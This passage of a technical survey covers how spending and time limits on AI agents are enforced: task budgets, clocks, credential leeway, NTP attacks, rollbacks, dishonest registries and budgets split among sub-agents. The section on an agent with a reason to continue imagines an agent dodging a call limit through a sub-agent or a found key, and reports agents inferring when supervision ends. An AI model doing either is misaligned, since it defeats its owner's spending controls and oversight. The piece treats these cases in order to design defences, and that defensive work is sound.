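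The countdown also differs from the bill, because an agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with every request, while the task budget counts each part only once. In Anthropic's example, a task of three requests uses 19,000 of a budget of 100,000 model tokens, although the software resends much of the text. The countdown can also restart from the full amount if the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and does not report how much the agent has already used.

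A budget that is clearly too small can be worse than none. Anthropic warns that it may lead the model to refuse the task, attempt much less of it or stop early, and recommends measuring typical use before choosing a figure. Adjusting work to the budget in this way is the self-management that supporters of this view want, but it depends on the model's judgement of what a task needs, which Lin and colleagues found unreliable in earlier models.

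In OpenAI's design, the model can mark a goal as complete, but only the user or the system can mark it as out of budget. Once that happens, the software starts no further rounds on its own, and the agent should summarise its progress and name the next useful step. According to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), the feature seems to rely mainly on prompts that the software inserts at the end of a round. The agent is therefore told to write the summary, and a single long round could apparently run past the budget before the software checks it.

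An owner also needs to know why an agent stopped, because a partial survey can look like a finished one. OpenAI's guide distinguishes reaching the budget from completing the goal. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the last message of each run has a field that shows whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. The software produces that record, so the researcher does not have to rely on the agent's account.

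### An agent with a reason to continue

These experiments mostly measure competence. In the negotiations, an agent that ran out of time got no deal, so keeping to the deadline served its own goal. Ma and colleagues counted late answers as wrong. Lin and colleagues' agents worked without a budget and only made estimates, and the agents in AgentTime had nothing to gain from an overrun. The results support telling an honest agent its remaining balance and the time. They also show that models differ too much for an owner to assume that a given model will keep to a limit.

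None of the experiments put the budget in conflict with the task. Suppose the researcher tells the coordinator to find every relevant paper, and after 100 paid calls it has a list of ten more that it has not read. It could report that they are unread, or it could get around the limit by asking a sub-agent to fetch them or using a key it found in a file. Testing this would require a task that does not fit within the budget, a working way around the limit, and a record of how often the agent uses it. High timekeeping scores would not predict the result, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko themselves warn that an agent's ability to reason about its limits may not match its willingness to follow them.

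A public investigation reportedly found that agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, used an outside signal to work out when their runs would end. An agent that can track time can finish its notes before the deadline, but it could also plan around the moment when supervision stops. That is a reason to enforce the limit outside the agent, but not to hide the remaining budget from it, because a gateway with a 100-call limit blocks the 101st call whether or not the agent knows how many calls it has left.

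## Which clocks and counters can be trusted

A gateway that applies its rules correctly can still let the coordinator exceed its limits if the gateway's clock is wrong or someone has restored an old copy of the balance. A clock error usually moves a deadline by seconds or minutes. Losing the count of what an agent has used can do more harm, because the agent may then get its whole budget a second time.

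### Wall clocks and monotonic clocks

Computers keep time in two ways. A wall clock gives the date and time of day. An administrator can reset it, and it may jump when the computer corrects it against a time server. A monotonic clock measures the time since some starting point, often when the computer was switched on, and it only moves forward. Its readings can't be compared with those from another computer, because the two clocks started at different times.

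Software should measure durations with a monotonic clock. Suppose the coordinator begins its 60 minutes at 12:00, and at 12:40 an administrator sets the wall clock back by half an hour. Software that subtracts the starting time from the wall-clock time will then calculate that only ten minutes have passed. It will stop the coordinator when the wall clock shows 13:00, after 90 minutes of work rather than the 60 it would have measured with a monotonic clock.

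If several computers have to apply the same deadline, it must be set by wall-clock time, because the time of day is the only clock reading they share. In JSON Web Token, a widely used format for signed credentials, the expiry time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. The example in the standard, 1300819380, is 18:43 UTC on 22 March 2011.

Monotonic clocks also have weaknesses. Some stop while the computer sleeps, and they generally start again from zero when it restarts. If the gateway restarts during the task, it needs a saved record of how much of the hour the coordinator had used, and it needs the wall clock to work out how long the outage lasted. It is safest to store both a deadline and the time remaining, and to stop the agent when the deadline passes or the time runs out.

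Ordinary hardware clocks are accurate enough for one gateway to enforce a one-hour limit. A clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million loses only 0.18 seconds in an hour. Enforcement is harder when two organisations have to agree on the time.

### A 60-second credential that works for four minutes

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) requires services to reject a credential at or after its expiry time, but permits "some small leeway, usually no more than a few minutes" for differences between clocks.

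Suppose the researcher's system issues a 60-second credential at 12:00, and a database allows three minutes of leeway. The database will accept the credential for

60 + 180 = 240 seconds

by its own clock, four times as long as the researcher intended. At one call every two seconds, the coordinator could make 120 calls instead of 30.

The leeway is meant to keep services with fast clocks from refusing credentials that are still valid. A service with a slow clock already accepts credentials for too long, and the leeway adds to the error. If the database's clock is two minutes slow, the credential works until 12:06.

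The shorter the credential's lifetime, the more the leeway matters:

| Intended lifetime | With 1 minute of leeway | With 3 minutes of leeway |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 61 minutes | 63 minutes |

Three extra minutes may not matter for a one-hour task, but they matter more for the five-minute credentials that some designers recommend as a way to stop a cancelled task, since the researcher might have to wait eight minutes for it to stop. The one-minute column is based on a copy of Docker's source code that openSUSE hosts, which adds 60 seconds when it checks a credential's expiry time.

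A service can apply the same leeway to a credential's start time. If it allows three minutes at each end, a credential valid from 13:00 to 13:01 could work from 12:57 to 13:04.

Services that synchronise their clocks well can reduce the leeway to a few seconds. They can also accept each credential only once by checking its identification number. They must then store each number until the leeway after the credential's expiry has passed, or the coordinator could present the credential again in the fourth minute.

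Both the expiry time and the identification number are optional in the standard, so a service that depends on them must reject credentials without them. A call ceiling is even less dependable, because Jones tells services to ignore any field they do not understand unless the application requires otherwise. If the researcher adds a field that sets a ceiling of 100 calls and the database's software does not recognise it, the database will accept the credential and enforce no ceiling.

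### MAGIQ's time budget

MAGIQ, whose hash chains count messages between two agents, also limits how long each agent may stay active. When a session opens, each agent reads the time from a trusted network clock and calculates

expiry time = current time + time budget

using its own owner's time budget. If the coordinator sends a request after the translation agent's expiry time, the translation agent replies that the session has expired and closes the connection. The coordinator applies its own limit before it sends a request.

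If both agents follow the protocol, the shorter time budget and the smaller message budget apply. The two kinds of limit behave differently once an attacker controls one of the agents. Suppose the researcher allows 12 messages and 60 minutes for a session, while the company that runs the translation agent allows 20 messages and 90 minutes:

| Agents that follow the protocol | Message limit | Time limit |
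|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 60 minutes |
| Only the coordinator | 12 | 60 minutes |
| Only the translation agent | 12 | 90 minutes |
| Neither | None | None |

The third row matters most to the researcher. An attacker who takes over the coordinator still can't send more than 12 messages, but can ignore the researcher's one-hour limit and keep going until the company's limit takes effect.

In the formulas of *MAGIQ*, the owner's signature covers the end of the hash chain and the number of messages, but not the time budget. The coordinator states its time budget in a message that it signs itself, so a compromised coordinator can state any figure. If the owner's software also signed a deadline, such as 13:00, the translation agent could enforce the researcher's time limit the same way it enforces the message limit. A signed duration would be weaker because the translation agent would not know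 when the task began.

That missing information also means that when a task has several sessions, only the coordinator can make sure they fit within the researcher's total time, and no other agent can check that it does. If the company allows ten sessions of 90 minutes, a compromised coordinator could stay in contact with the translation agent for 15 hours.

Even a limit that is enforced stops only the conversation between the agents. After 13:00 the translation agent refuses to answer, but the coordinator can still call its own model, search its files or contact services outside the system. A researcher who pays for the model would keep paying for those calls. To end the work, the researcher needs either a gateway that refuses the model calls or control of the machine the coordinator runs on.

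MAGIQ's security proof represents time as a single counter that never goes backwards and that every party can read but none can forge. This counter combines the best properties of the two kinds of clock. Real computers can only approximate it, usually by asking a server over a network. The attacker in the proof controls that network and may delay or drop any message, but can't interfere with the clock. *MAGIQ* acknowledges that cryptography establishes all its guarantees except those that involve time.

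### Getting the time over a network

Most computers set their wall clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which at first had no strong security. IETF Journal's *A New Security Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* gives three reasons: the time of day was not a secret, authenticating a timestamp added delay, and few people expected attacks on clocks.

Rozen-Schiff (2024), in *NTP Extention with Khronos*, describes attacks that shift a device's clock by interfering with its NTP traffic or taking over the time servers. An attacker who turns a database's clock back can make it accept expired credentials. The damage isn't limited to agents, and SIDN's *Security flaws in Network Time Protocol make other (security) protocols vulnerable* warns of effects on the internet's system for looking up names.

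*Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, by Franke, Sibold and colleagues, adds authentication in two stages. The device first opens an encrypted connection to a server, checks the server's certificate and agrees on secret keys. It then sends ordinary time requests with extra fields that those keys protect. An attacker on the network can no longer forge an answer or alter the time inside one, but can still hold an answer back.

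Delay matters because of how NTP calculates a correction. The device notes when its request leaves (*T*₁) and when the answer arrives (*T*₄). The server notes when the request arrives (*T*₂) and when the answer leaves (*T*₃). The device then adjusts its clock by

((*T*₂ − *T*₁) + (*T*₃ − *T*₄)) ÷ 2

which is correct only if both journeys take equally long. Suppose the two clocks agree and each journey takes 0.02 seconds, but an attacker holds the answer for two seconds. The four times are 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 2.04, so the device calculates a correction of −1 and sets its clock back by one second. Every deadline on that device now falls a second late, although each message was authentic.

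The error is half the added delay, so an attacker who wants ten extra minutes has to delay an answer by 20 minutes. A device can prevent this by accepting only exchanges that take less than a second, which keeps the error below half a second. Repeating the attack does not increase the error, because each exchange makes a new comparison between the device and the server. An attacker could instead block all the answers and leave the device to its own clock, which at 50 parts per million would drift by about two minutes in a month. Either effect is negligible for a one-hour budget.

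The IETF standard for Network Time Security also describes risks other than delay. One arises when a device first checks a server's certificate. Certificates have expiry dates, so the device needs the approximate time before it can securely request the exact time. Another is that an attacker may strip the protection away, which works if the device will fall back to ordinary NTP. A separate IETF list of threats to time protocols includes fraud at the original source, such as a false GPS signal. Authentication doesn't help in that case, because an uncompromised server would pass on the wrong time with a valid signature.

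Roughtime, another protocol for secure time, lets a device prove that a server gave the wrong time. The device sends a random number, and the server signs that number together with the time and a margin of error. The signature shows that the answer is no older than the request. The device then sends a second server a number derived from the first answer, which proves that the second answer came later. If the second server's time is earlier than the first's by more than the margins allow, at least one server is wrong, and the device can show the signed answers to others as evidence. Roughtime is accurate to within seconds, which is enough for a deadline of 13:00.

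A secure clock does not help when an order to stop is delayed. If the researcher cancels the task at 12:20 and an attacker holds back the message, the database will keep serving the coordinator until the coordinator's credential expires.

### Time inside protected hardware

So far we have assumed that the computer's operator is honest. The researcher might not want to assume this when another company runs the gateway. Protected hardware can run the gateway's code in memory that the operator cannot read or change, so the operator can't edit the balance or the deadline stored there.

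If the protected code gets the time from the operating system, the operator can still supply any value. Some processors give protected code a timer that the operating system cannot alter. Many computers also have a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that has its own clock and can sign the clock's readings.

A trustworthy reading can still be out of date by the time the code uses it. Suppose the protected code reads 12:59, confirms that the coordinator has a minute left and prepares to forward a call. The operator pauses the program for ten minutes, then resumes it, and the call goes out at 13:09 without another check. The database should also check the deadline, since the gateway's operator does not control the database's clock.

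### Restoring a balance that was already spent

In a rollback, someone replaces the current state of a system with an older copy. Suppose a gateway saves a backup at 12:10, when the coordinator has 90 calls left. By 12:40 it has 20 left. If the operator then restores the backup, the coordinator has 90 again and can make

80 + 90 = 170 calls

in total. The operator may be helping the coordinator to cheat, or may simply be recovering from a disk failure. Signing the stored balance doesn't prevent the problem, because the old copy also has a valid signature.

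Agents that count each other's messages face the same risk. In MAGIQ, the translation agent records the coordinator's position in the hash chain. If the company restores an old copy of the translation agent, it will accept values the coordinator has already used. A coordinator that follows the protocol deletes each value after sending it, but a compromised one could keep them all and send them again. The translation agent must also record which of the registry's permissions it has seen, and a rollback would erase part of that record.

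A rollback is more serious on the owner's side. MAGIQ signs with a large set of keys, each of which must sign only once, and the owner's software records which keys it has used. If that record is rolled back, the software could sign two different statements with the same key, which can let an attacker forge signatures. *MAGIQ* assumes that honest parties protect their stored state, so its security proof does not cover any of these cases.

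A hardware monotonic counter prevents a rollback from going unnoticed. It is a number in a chip that software can increase but never reduce. A gateway could use one as follows:

1. Before a paid call, the gateway raises the hardware counter from 41 to 42.
2. It saves the new balance with the label 42 and signs both.
3. It forwards the call.
4. After a restart, it compares the label on the saved balance with the hardware counter.

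If someone restores the balance labeled 12, the gateway reads 42 from the chip and refuses to continue. This works only if the backup doesn't include the chip's contents. Some virtual machines have a simulated security chip whose contents are saved in the backup, so restoring it would turn back the counter along with the balance.

A power failure between steps 1 and 2 leaves the counter at 42 and the label at 41, even though nobody has attacked the gateway. It is safer for the gateway to stop until the owner has checked the records than to count one more call as used and carry on, because an attacker could cause a power failure deliberately and use the same exception.

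Hardware counters can also be slow, and their memory wears out after a limited number of writes. Suppose each call uses one increment, and a chip takes 0.1 seconds per increment and lasts for a million increments. The chip could support at most ten calls a second. If 100 agents each made one paid call a minute, they would use 144,000 increments a day and wear out the counter within a week.

The gateway can reduce the wear by reserving calls in batches. It raises the hardware counter once, marks 20 calls as spent and hands them out from ordinary memory. The chip in the example would then last about 20 weeks. After a crash, the gateway has no record of how many of the 20 the coordinator used, so it has to count them all as used. The coordinator might lose up to 20 calls, but it can't gain any.

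A balance can increase because the owner extended the budget, not only because of an attack. SAGA, for example, lets owners log in to reset their agents' contact counters and upload new one-time keys. A separate log of these changes would help an owner tell an approved extension from a rollback or a change made with a stolen password.

### When the registry itself is dishonest

A registry that keeps the counters can also change them deliberately. Laws and colleagues examined this threat in SAGA, whose registry hands out the one-time keys that let one agent contact another. Of the 16 attacks they carried out on their own test system, four allowed contact that an owner had not authorised, for instance by issuing extra keys or altering the stored counts.

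SAGA limits the damage a dishonest registry can do, because the owner creates and signs each one-time key and the owner's agent holds its secret half. The registry can ignore a caller's budget of ten and give it all 100 keys in stock, but it can't make a working key. The size of the stock is therefore an upper limit, as long as the receiving agent accepts each key only once. MAGIQ has no stock of keys, and its registry signs a new permission for each session. A dishonest registry could therefore permit any number of sessions, although the message limit within each session would still hold.

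Keeping ordinary copies of a registry does not protect it against a machine that sends false information. The usual method for keeping copies consistent needs three machines to survive the failure of one, but it assumes that a faulty machine stops working. Protection against one machine that sends false information takes at least four machines, and they have to exchange many more messages to agree on each change.

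Laws and colleagues compared this kind of replication with two methods that use fewer resources. In monitoring, the cloud operator records every request to the registry and every change to its database, then checks that the two match. In auditing, users send test requests with known correct answers.

| Method | Throughput on the commonest requests, compared with SAGA | Effect on a dishonest registry |
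|---|---|---|
| Replication | About 1% | Prevents false counts if few enough machines are dishonest |
| Monitoring | About 95% | Detects false counts after a short delay |
| Auditing | About 85% | May detect false answers, depending on the tests |

At 1%, a registry able to handle 1,000 requests a minute would handle about ten. That figure also depends on the database the researchers chose. The tests replicated only the database, not the software that makes access decisions, and all the machines were containers on one computer. The auditing figure comes from tests in which a quarter of the traffic was test requests, and it would change with the amount of auditing.

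The difference for an individual agent is smaller. In estimates for agents and servers on different continents, contacting the registry added 0.32 seconds to a task in ordinary SAGA and 2.45 seconds with replication. The language models took between 8 and 34 seconds. That wait could be acceptable in a small registry for sensitive agents, but the loss of throughput would be too great in one that serves thousands of agents.

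Laws and colleagues therefore propose dividing the registry and replicating only the part that holds the most sensitive agents. With one replicated part and nine monitored ones, the average wait rose to 0.63 seconds. Agents in the replicated part would still wait longer than that, because the average includes agents in the monitored parts, which wait less.

Monitoring works well for counters because it tracks every key. If the registry gives an eleventh key to a caller with a budget of ten, the response no longer matches the balance the monitor has calculated. In the tests, the monitor allowed 100 milliseconds for a request and its database change to appear, and it detected every attack. The tests assumed that the logs were complete and unaltered, so the method mostly shifts the owner's trust from the registry to the cloud operator.

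How quickly auditing works depends on how often the registry cheats. If it cheats on a share *α* of requests, and auditors make *m* effective checks every *δ* seconds, the average time to detection is

*δ* ÷ (1 − (1 − *α*)^*m*)

provided that each check notices any attack on it. With three effective checks every 15 seconds, a registry that cheats on 30% of requests lasts 23 seconds on average. One that cheats on a single request in a thousand lasts about 83 minutes, which is longer than the coordinator's whole task.

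The formula also assumes that the registry treats auditors like everyone else. A registry could give extra keys to one accomplice without identifying the auditors, by answering everyone else correctly. The auditors' four standard checks would miss this, because they test only whether the registry rejects a false user, removes a cancelled agent, blocks forbidden contact and allows permitted contact. None of them tests whether the registry refuses another key once a budget is used up. Adding that check would be easy, but it would still reveal only cheating that affects the auditors' own agents.

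Both methods also act after the event. Once the accomplice has an extra key, repairing the registry does not undo the contact. A repair that replaces the registry's software with a clean copy must not also restore old balances.

### Clones that share an identity

An honest registry can still miscount if several agents appear as one, or one owner appears as many. In SAGA, a clone (a copy of an agent that has the same keys) must work under the original's identity. Syros and colleagues argue that this limits the clone to what the original could do.

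The argument is sound for counts when somebody else keeps the count. If the coordinator has ten requests left with the translation agent and copies itself, the two copies share the ten. In MAGIQ, both copies would also try to send the same next value from the hash chain, and the translation agent would reject it the second time.

A call limit fails when the agent stores its own remaining count, because copying the agent also copies the count. If a coordinator with "63 calls left" in its memory copies itself, the two copies can make 126 calls in total. This resembles a rollback, except that the old and new copies run at the same time.

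Time budgets offer less protection when an agent can copy itself, no matter who keeps the clock. If the coordinator makes four copies of itself at 12:00, all five can work until a 13:00 deadline and together use five hours of computing. A researcher who worries about the cost has to limit something the copies share, such as money or model tokens.

### One owner with 20 agents

An owner can avoid the restrictions on clones by registering each copy as a separate agent. Syros and colleagues say SAGA prevents attacks with multiple identities because each agent needs a unique, registered identity. This requirement stops an agent from inventing identities for itself, but it doesn't limit how many agents a person may register.

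SAGA's budgets apply to each calling agent separately. If the translation agent's policy allows each of Bob's agents ten one-time keys, he can register 20 agents and draw 200 keys. He could also get them with a single agent by registering it under a new name whenever its keys ran out.

Suppose a second customer, Carol, has one agent. The table compares three ways to set the limit:

| Limit | Most that Bob's 20 agents can take | What remains for Carol |
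|---|---|---|
| 10 per agent, with unlimited keys | 200 | 10 |
| 10 per agent, with 100 keys in stock | 100 | Possibly none |
| 10 per owner, with 100 keys in stock | 10 | 10 |

Only the per-owner limit protects both the company and Carol. SAGA and MAGIQ do not offer one, but adding it would be a small change. Every agent's identifier begins with its owner's name, so the registry already has the information to add up an owner's contacts.

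Limits per owner have drawbacks too. If Bob's 20 agents do useful, separate work, ten keys may be too few, and one faulty agent could use them all before the other 19 make contact. The company could give each agent a small limit within a larger one for its owner, such as five keys per agent and 40 per owner. It could also reserve some of its stock for regular customers.

A limit per owner depends on a reliable check of who the owner is, because a person with two accepted accounts would get two limits. Laws and colleagues found that a dishonest registry could skip SAGA's identity check and admit users who do not exist. The company's stock of 100 keys would then be the only limit left.

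## Whether a budget survives being split among sub-agents

A limit per owner stops Bob from multiplying his allowance by registering more agents. The researcher instead needs one allowance of 100 paid calls to cover the coordinator and every sub-agent it brings in. Attenuation does not enforce that total, because it lets five sub-agents each have a limit of 100 calls. The total stays within 100 only if the coordinator divides the budget properly and the records stay correct when programs crash or messages are lost.

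### A rule about the sum

In *Agent Contracts*, a contract sets out an agent's task, resources, time limit and conditions for success. A coordinating agent writes smaller contracts for its sub-agents, and the shares it gives them must satisfy

*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ ≤ *R*

where *R* is the coordinator's own budget. The rule applies separately to each unit, such as calls, model tokens or dollars. It applies again whenever a sub-agent divides its share, so further levels of delegation cannot increase the total. If the coordinator gives its first sub-agent all 100 calls, it has none left for the other four.

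The framework recommends holding back 10% to 15% of the budget for unexpected costs. The coordinator can divide the rest equally, let the sub-agents request what they need, or estimate how much work each one has. With estimates, the formula is

share = (agent's estimate ÷ sum of estimates) × (budget − reserve)

Suppose the coordinator has 100 calls and keeps ten in reserve. It divides the rest among two search agents and a translation agent in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, based on how much work it expects each to do, so they get 40, 30 and 20 calls. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused calls return to the reserve. If the first search agent uses only 25 of its 40 calls, the other 15 bring the reserve to 25, which the coordinator can hand out as needed.

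*Agent Contracts* reports four experiments, all with the older models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems, each with and without a contract | Average use fell from 34,606 to 3,461 model tokens; problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which may be chance |
| Research pipeline | 50 topics, three agents, with and without contracts | The shares never added up to more than the total |
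| Crisis messages | 24 urgent scenarios, with and without a contract | 23% fewer model tokens at similar quality |
| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles under three contracts, from urgent to balanced | 70% solved with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 86% with medium reasoning and 90 seconds |

Only the research pipeline tested the allocation rule. In each run with contracts, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence with a total of 100,000 model tokens. "Zero violations" means that their shares always fitted within that total, not that every agent kept to its share. In one run, an agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, because the monitor checks usage only between actions. Even a 15% reserve would not have covered the extra 16,000, so the run could have stayed within the total only if the other two agents used less than their shares.

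The quality of the reports also varied less with contracts, by a factor of 26.7, but most of that difference came from one run without a contract that failed badly. If that run is excluded, the factor falls to 1.4.

The 90% saving in code review provides little evidence about dividing a budget. The agents with a contract used on average only 7% of their 50,000 tokens, so the token limit can rarely have stopped them. Their prompts also showed how much budget remained, and they had at most three rounds of revision, compared with six for the agents without a contract. Either difference could explain much of the saving.

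None of the experiments involved sub-agents that spent from the budget at the same time or divided their shares further. *Agent Contracts* also reports no tests with crashes or lost replies, which can cause total spending to exceed the budget even when the budget was divided correctly.

### Budgets that a program can move but not copy

A simple programming mistake can break the allocation rule. Software usually stores a balance as a number, which a program can copy repeatedly. A developer who passes "100 calls left" to five sub-agents has given each of them 100 calls, possibly without noticing.

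Khan prevents this with an affine type, a kind of value that a program can use at most once. The programming language Rust already has such types, which its compiler uses to prevent memory errors. Khan's Budget object works in the same way. A program can hand it to another part of the program, but cannot copy it. In simplified form, dividing the coordinator's budget looks like this:

```rust
let (search, translation) = budget.split(60, 40)?;
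budget.spend(1)?;   // compile error: budget has already moved
```

The first line uses up the original object and creates two new ones, worth 60 and 40 calls. The second line tries to spend from the original after the coordinator has given it away, so the compiler rejects the program before the mistake can cost money. Spending also uses up the current object and returns a smaller one each time.

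A program may discard a Budget without spending it. The unspent amount is then lost, but the total cannot go over the limit. Linear types, which are stricter, would force the program to account for every unit.

To test the rules, Khan wrote nine small programs that each broke one of them, and the compiler rejected all nine. It also rejected three Rust versions of the race between sub-agents described in the section on gateways. One version gave two sub-agents the same budget, another copied the budget, and the third reused the original budget after splitting it.

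A program can also avoid this race with a lock. In a test with a limit that allowed one call but not a second, Khan's Rust code, a Python counter with a lock and the software from *Agent Contracts* all stopped after one call. The affine type therefore doesn't produce a tighter limit than a lock, but it lets the compiler catch a mistake that could otherwise lead to overspending, as a forgotten lock can.

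The guarantee holds only within a single program. Suppose the coordinator gives 40 calls to a translation agent on another company's computer. Its program has to turn the Budget object into a message, and messages can be copied. If the network delivers the message twice, the receiving program might create two budgets of 40, and neither compiler would detect the error. Khan only sketches a service for budgets that span several programs.

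The method also has limits within a single program. The type protects the bookkeeping, not the price estimates, so if the software underestimates the price of a call, it will deduct too little from a valid Budget. Khan also has not proved that the compiled program keeps every property of the source code. Few existing agents could use the method as it stands, since none of the 21 agent frameworks in his catalogue of overspending incidents is written in Rust.

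### Three payments from a budget of two

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a failure that can occur even if the coordinator divides its budget correctly. Suppose it has two paid calls left and gives one each to sub-agents A and B:

| Step | Event | Calls available in the records | Paid calls made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and B receive one call each | 2 | 0 |
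| 1 | B makes its call | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A sends its call, but the network loses the reply | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | The software managing A times out, assumes that A has failed and returns the unit | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B receives the returned unit and spends it | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | A's original call completes | 0 | 3 |

The researcher pays for three calls from a budget of two because, in step 3, the software treated silence as proof that A's call had failed. The shares never added up to more than two, so the allocation rule held. A lock on the balance would not have helped, because the software updated the balance without any race.

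Waiting longer before the refund makes the failure rarer but does not rule it out, because the database may still be processing the call when the timeout expires.

Many services accept an identification number with each request so they can recognise a repeat and avoid carrying it out twice. This protects the researcher if A resends its call, but it doesn't stop B's second call, which is a new request with its own number. The researcher could request a refund from the database afterwards, but the third call will already have happened, and some actions, such as disclosing private data, can't be undone.

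### Keeping uncertain calls charged

The gateways described earlier keep a call charged while its outcome is unclear. Zhu and Wang extend this principle to a budget spread over several agents and machines. Their design has four main steps:

1. **Exclusive shares.** Every unit of the budget has exactly one holder. When the coordinator gives a sub-agent ten calls, its own balance falls by ten, and it cannot spend those calls while the transfer is under way.
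2. **Reservation.** Before a sub-agent makes a call, its software sets aside the maximum cost and saves a record. The record ties the reservation to one particular action and one receiver.
3. **Quarantine.** Just before the call can go out, the software marks the reserved amount as uncertain and saves that too.
4. **Proof.** The amount stays charged until the gateway in front of the service supplies signed evidence of what happened.

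A signed receipt marks the cost of the call as spent and returns the rest of the reservation. Signed evidence that the call did not happen, and cannot happen later, returns the whole amount. If no evidence arrives, the amount stays in quarantine, or an administrator permanently writes it off.

At every moment, the records must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

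The terms have these meanings, with possible figures for the coordinator's 100 calls:

| Term | Meaning | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Available | An agent can still spend them | 40 |
| In transit | One agent has given them up, and another has not yet accepted them | 10 |
| Reserved | Set aside for calls that have not gone out | 2 |
| Quarantined | Attached to calls that may have gone out, with an unknown result | 3 |
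| Committed | Spent, with a receipt | 44 |
| Forfeited | Written off because nobody could establish the result | 1 |
| Issued | The original budget | 100 |

In the example with A and B, the timeout in step 3 would now free no budget for B, because the records would show one call committed and one in quarantine. When A's call completed, its unit would move from quarantine to committed, and the researcher would pay for two calls.

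Zhu and Wang have A's software save the record before it sends the call, because a crash after sending but before saving could leave a paid call that appears nowhere in the ledger. They accept a different problem in exchange. If the software crashes after step 3 but before it sends anything, the unit stays in quarantine although no call took place, and the coordinator may lose the use of it for some time.

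To recover a unit from quarantine, the coordinator's software first asks the gateway to refuse A's old request if it arrives late. The gateway must also certify that it never accepted the request, because it may have done so just before the block and may still be carrying it out.

An ordinary web service may offer nothing of the kind. Zhu and Wang distinguish three cases:

| What the service or agent provides | What the budget system can promise |
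|---|---|
| Receipts, answers about past requests and a way to block old ones | A limit on actual calls, and a way to recover unused units |
| Receipts only | No unsafe refunds, but some units may never come back |
| Only the agent's own report | Records that balance, with no guarantee about actual spending |

The researcher's own gateway could provide the first kind of evidence about which calls it sent, but the database would still have to confirm whether a call that got no reply took effect. For many literature databases, the realistic choice is to count such a call as spent.

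### When sub-agents bring budgets back together

A split budget may also need to be recombined, because several sub-agents may later pass their results and remaining budgets to one agent. Suppose two search agents each tell a reviewing agent that 15 calls are left. The reviewer can have 30 calls if these are separate shares, but if both agents mean the same 15, adding the numbers would create 15 calls that the researcher never approved.

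Zhu and Wang's system traces each unit back to the original budget, checks that the shares do not overlap, and moves them from the search agents to the reviewer in a single step. The reviewer cannot just add up reported balances. When Zhu and Wang weakened these checks in a small model, a budget of four units became eight.

If a sub-agent disappears with unused calls, the coordinator can't take back the last balance the sub-agent reported, because the sub-agent may have used some of it since. The coordinator has to block the old share at the gateway and account for every call the sub-agent sent before reusing what remains.

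### Proofs and small tests

Zhu and Wang prove that the ledger always balances and that settled charges plus the maximum cost of uncertain calls never exceed the budget. They prove the second result assuming that agents cannot bypass the gateway, saved records survive crashes, and no call costs more than its reservation. An agent with its own API key would break the first assumption, and charges for hidden text could break the third.

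The researchers also used model checking, in which software explores every state that a small version of a system can reach. Their main model, with two budget units and two agents, had 16,592 states, and the software found no violation in any of them. When they changed the rules to allow a refund after a timeout, the software quickly found the failure described above. A second model, for splitting and merging budgets, had only 21 states.

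A more realistic test used a small version with two programs that saved their records in SQLite databases. The ten test cases included nine forced crashes, some just before and some just after a program saved a reservation. The system never exceeded its budget, even when a call completed after the software had given up on it.

These tests support the rules for uncertain calls better than the rules for delegation. The coordinator and the translation company would need to transfer budgets between separate databases and merge them, but the SQLite version did neither. The tests also used no language models or real paid services. Nobody has yet shown how often budget would get stuck in quarantine in a working deployment, which could determine whether the design is practical.

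### When the network splits

Suppose one of the coordinator's calls has not yet gone to any sub-agent when the connection between sub-agents P and Q fails. Both know that one call is left. Zhu and Wang prove that no system can leave the call available to both sub-agents and also guarantee that only one of them uses it.

The proof compares three situations:

- Only P needs the call. The system promised that either agent could use it, so P must be able to go ahead.
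- Only Q needs the call, so Q must be able to go ahead.
- Both need it. P has exactly the same information as in the first situation and goes ahead. Q has the same information as in the second and also goes ahead.

Two calls then use one unit. The result holds even if neither agent crashes and both keep perfect records. Choosing at random doesn't prevent the overspend, because if each agent independently went ahead half the time, both would do so in a quarter of the cases where both needed the call.

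Comparing records after the connection returns would not undo the second call. The comparison might not reveal that call either, because both agents would have recorded a balance of zero, as in the race at the gateway.

The coordinator can avoid the problem by assigning the last call to P before the connection fails. P can then use it without asking anyone, and Q has to refuse. The coordinator has to give up the promise that either agent can use the call, because that promise caused the problem.

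Database researchers developed this approach long before AI agents, and Zhu and Wang credit two of their methods. Escrow transactions set aside part of a quantity for each operation, so that several operations can change the quantity at once without crossing a limit. Bounded counters divide the right to subtract from a number among copies of a database. If three disconnected copies hold the rights to 40, 30 and 30 units of a stock of 100, each can record sales up to its share, and total sales cannot exceed 100. Zhu and Wang's contribution is to connect such shares to chains of delegation and to actions outside the database.

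### Dividing in advance or asking each time

A researcher could divide the 100 calls among the sub-agents at the start, or keep them in a shared balance and have every sub-agent request permission before each call. Divided budgets keep working when the network fails, but like MAGIQ's message chains, they can leave part of the budget with agents that don't need it. A shared balance wastes less, but a sub-agent that cannot reach it has to stop.

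Khan's race experiment, with its calls of 23 units and reservations of 31, also shows how much a poor division can waste:

| Arrangement | Total budget | Sub-agents that ran | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Splitting the total of 60 units equally gave each sub-agent 20, which was too little for any of the calls, so none of the budget was used. One sub-agent could have run if its share had been at least 31 units.

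In another test, Khan connected his software to Rig, a Rust framework for building agents, and let four sub-agents draw on a shared pool of five cents. They spent four cents in total, making 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The busiest made nearly twice as many calls as an equal split would have given it. The sub-agents drew on the pool as needed without exceeding the limit, but this was a single deployment with one workload. First come, first served can also leave little for an agent that starts late, so if translation comes after searching, the researcher should set some calls aside for it.

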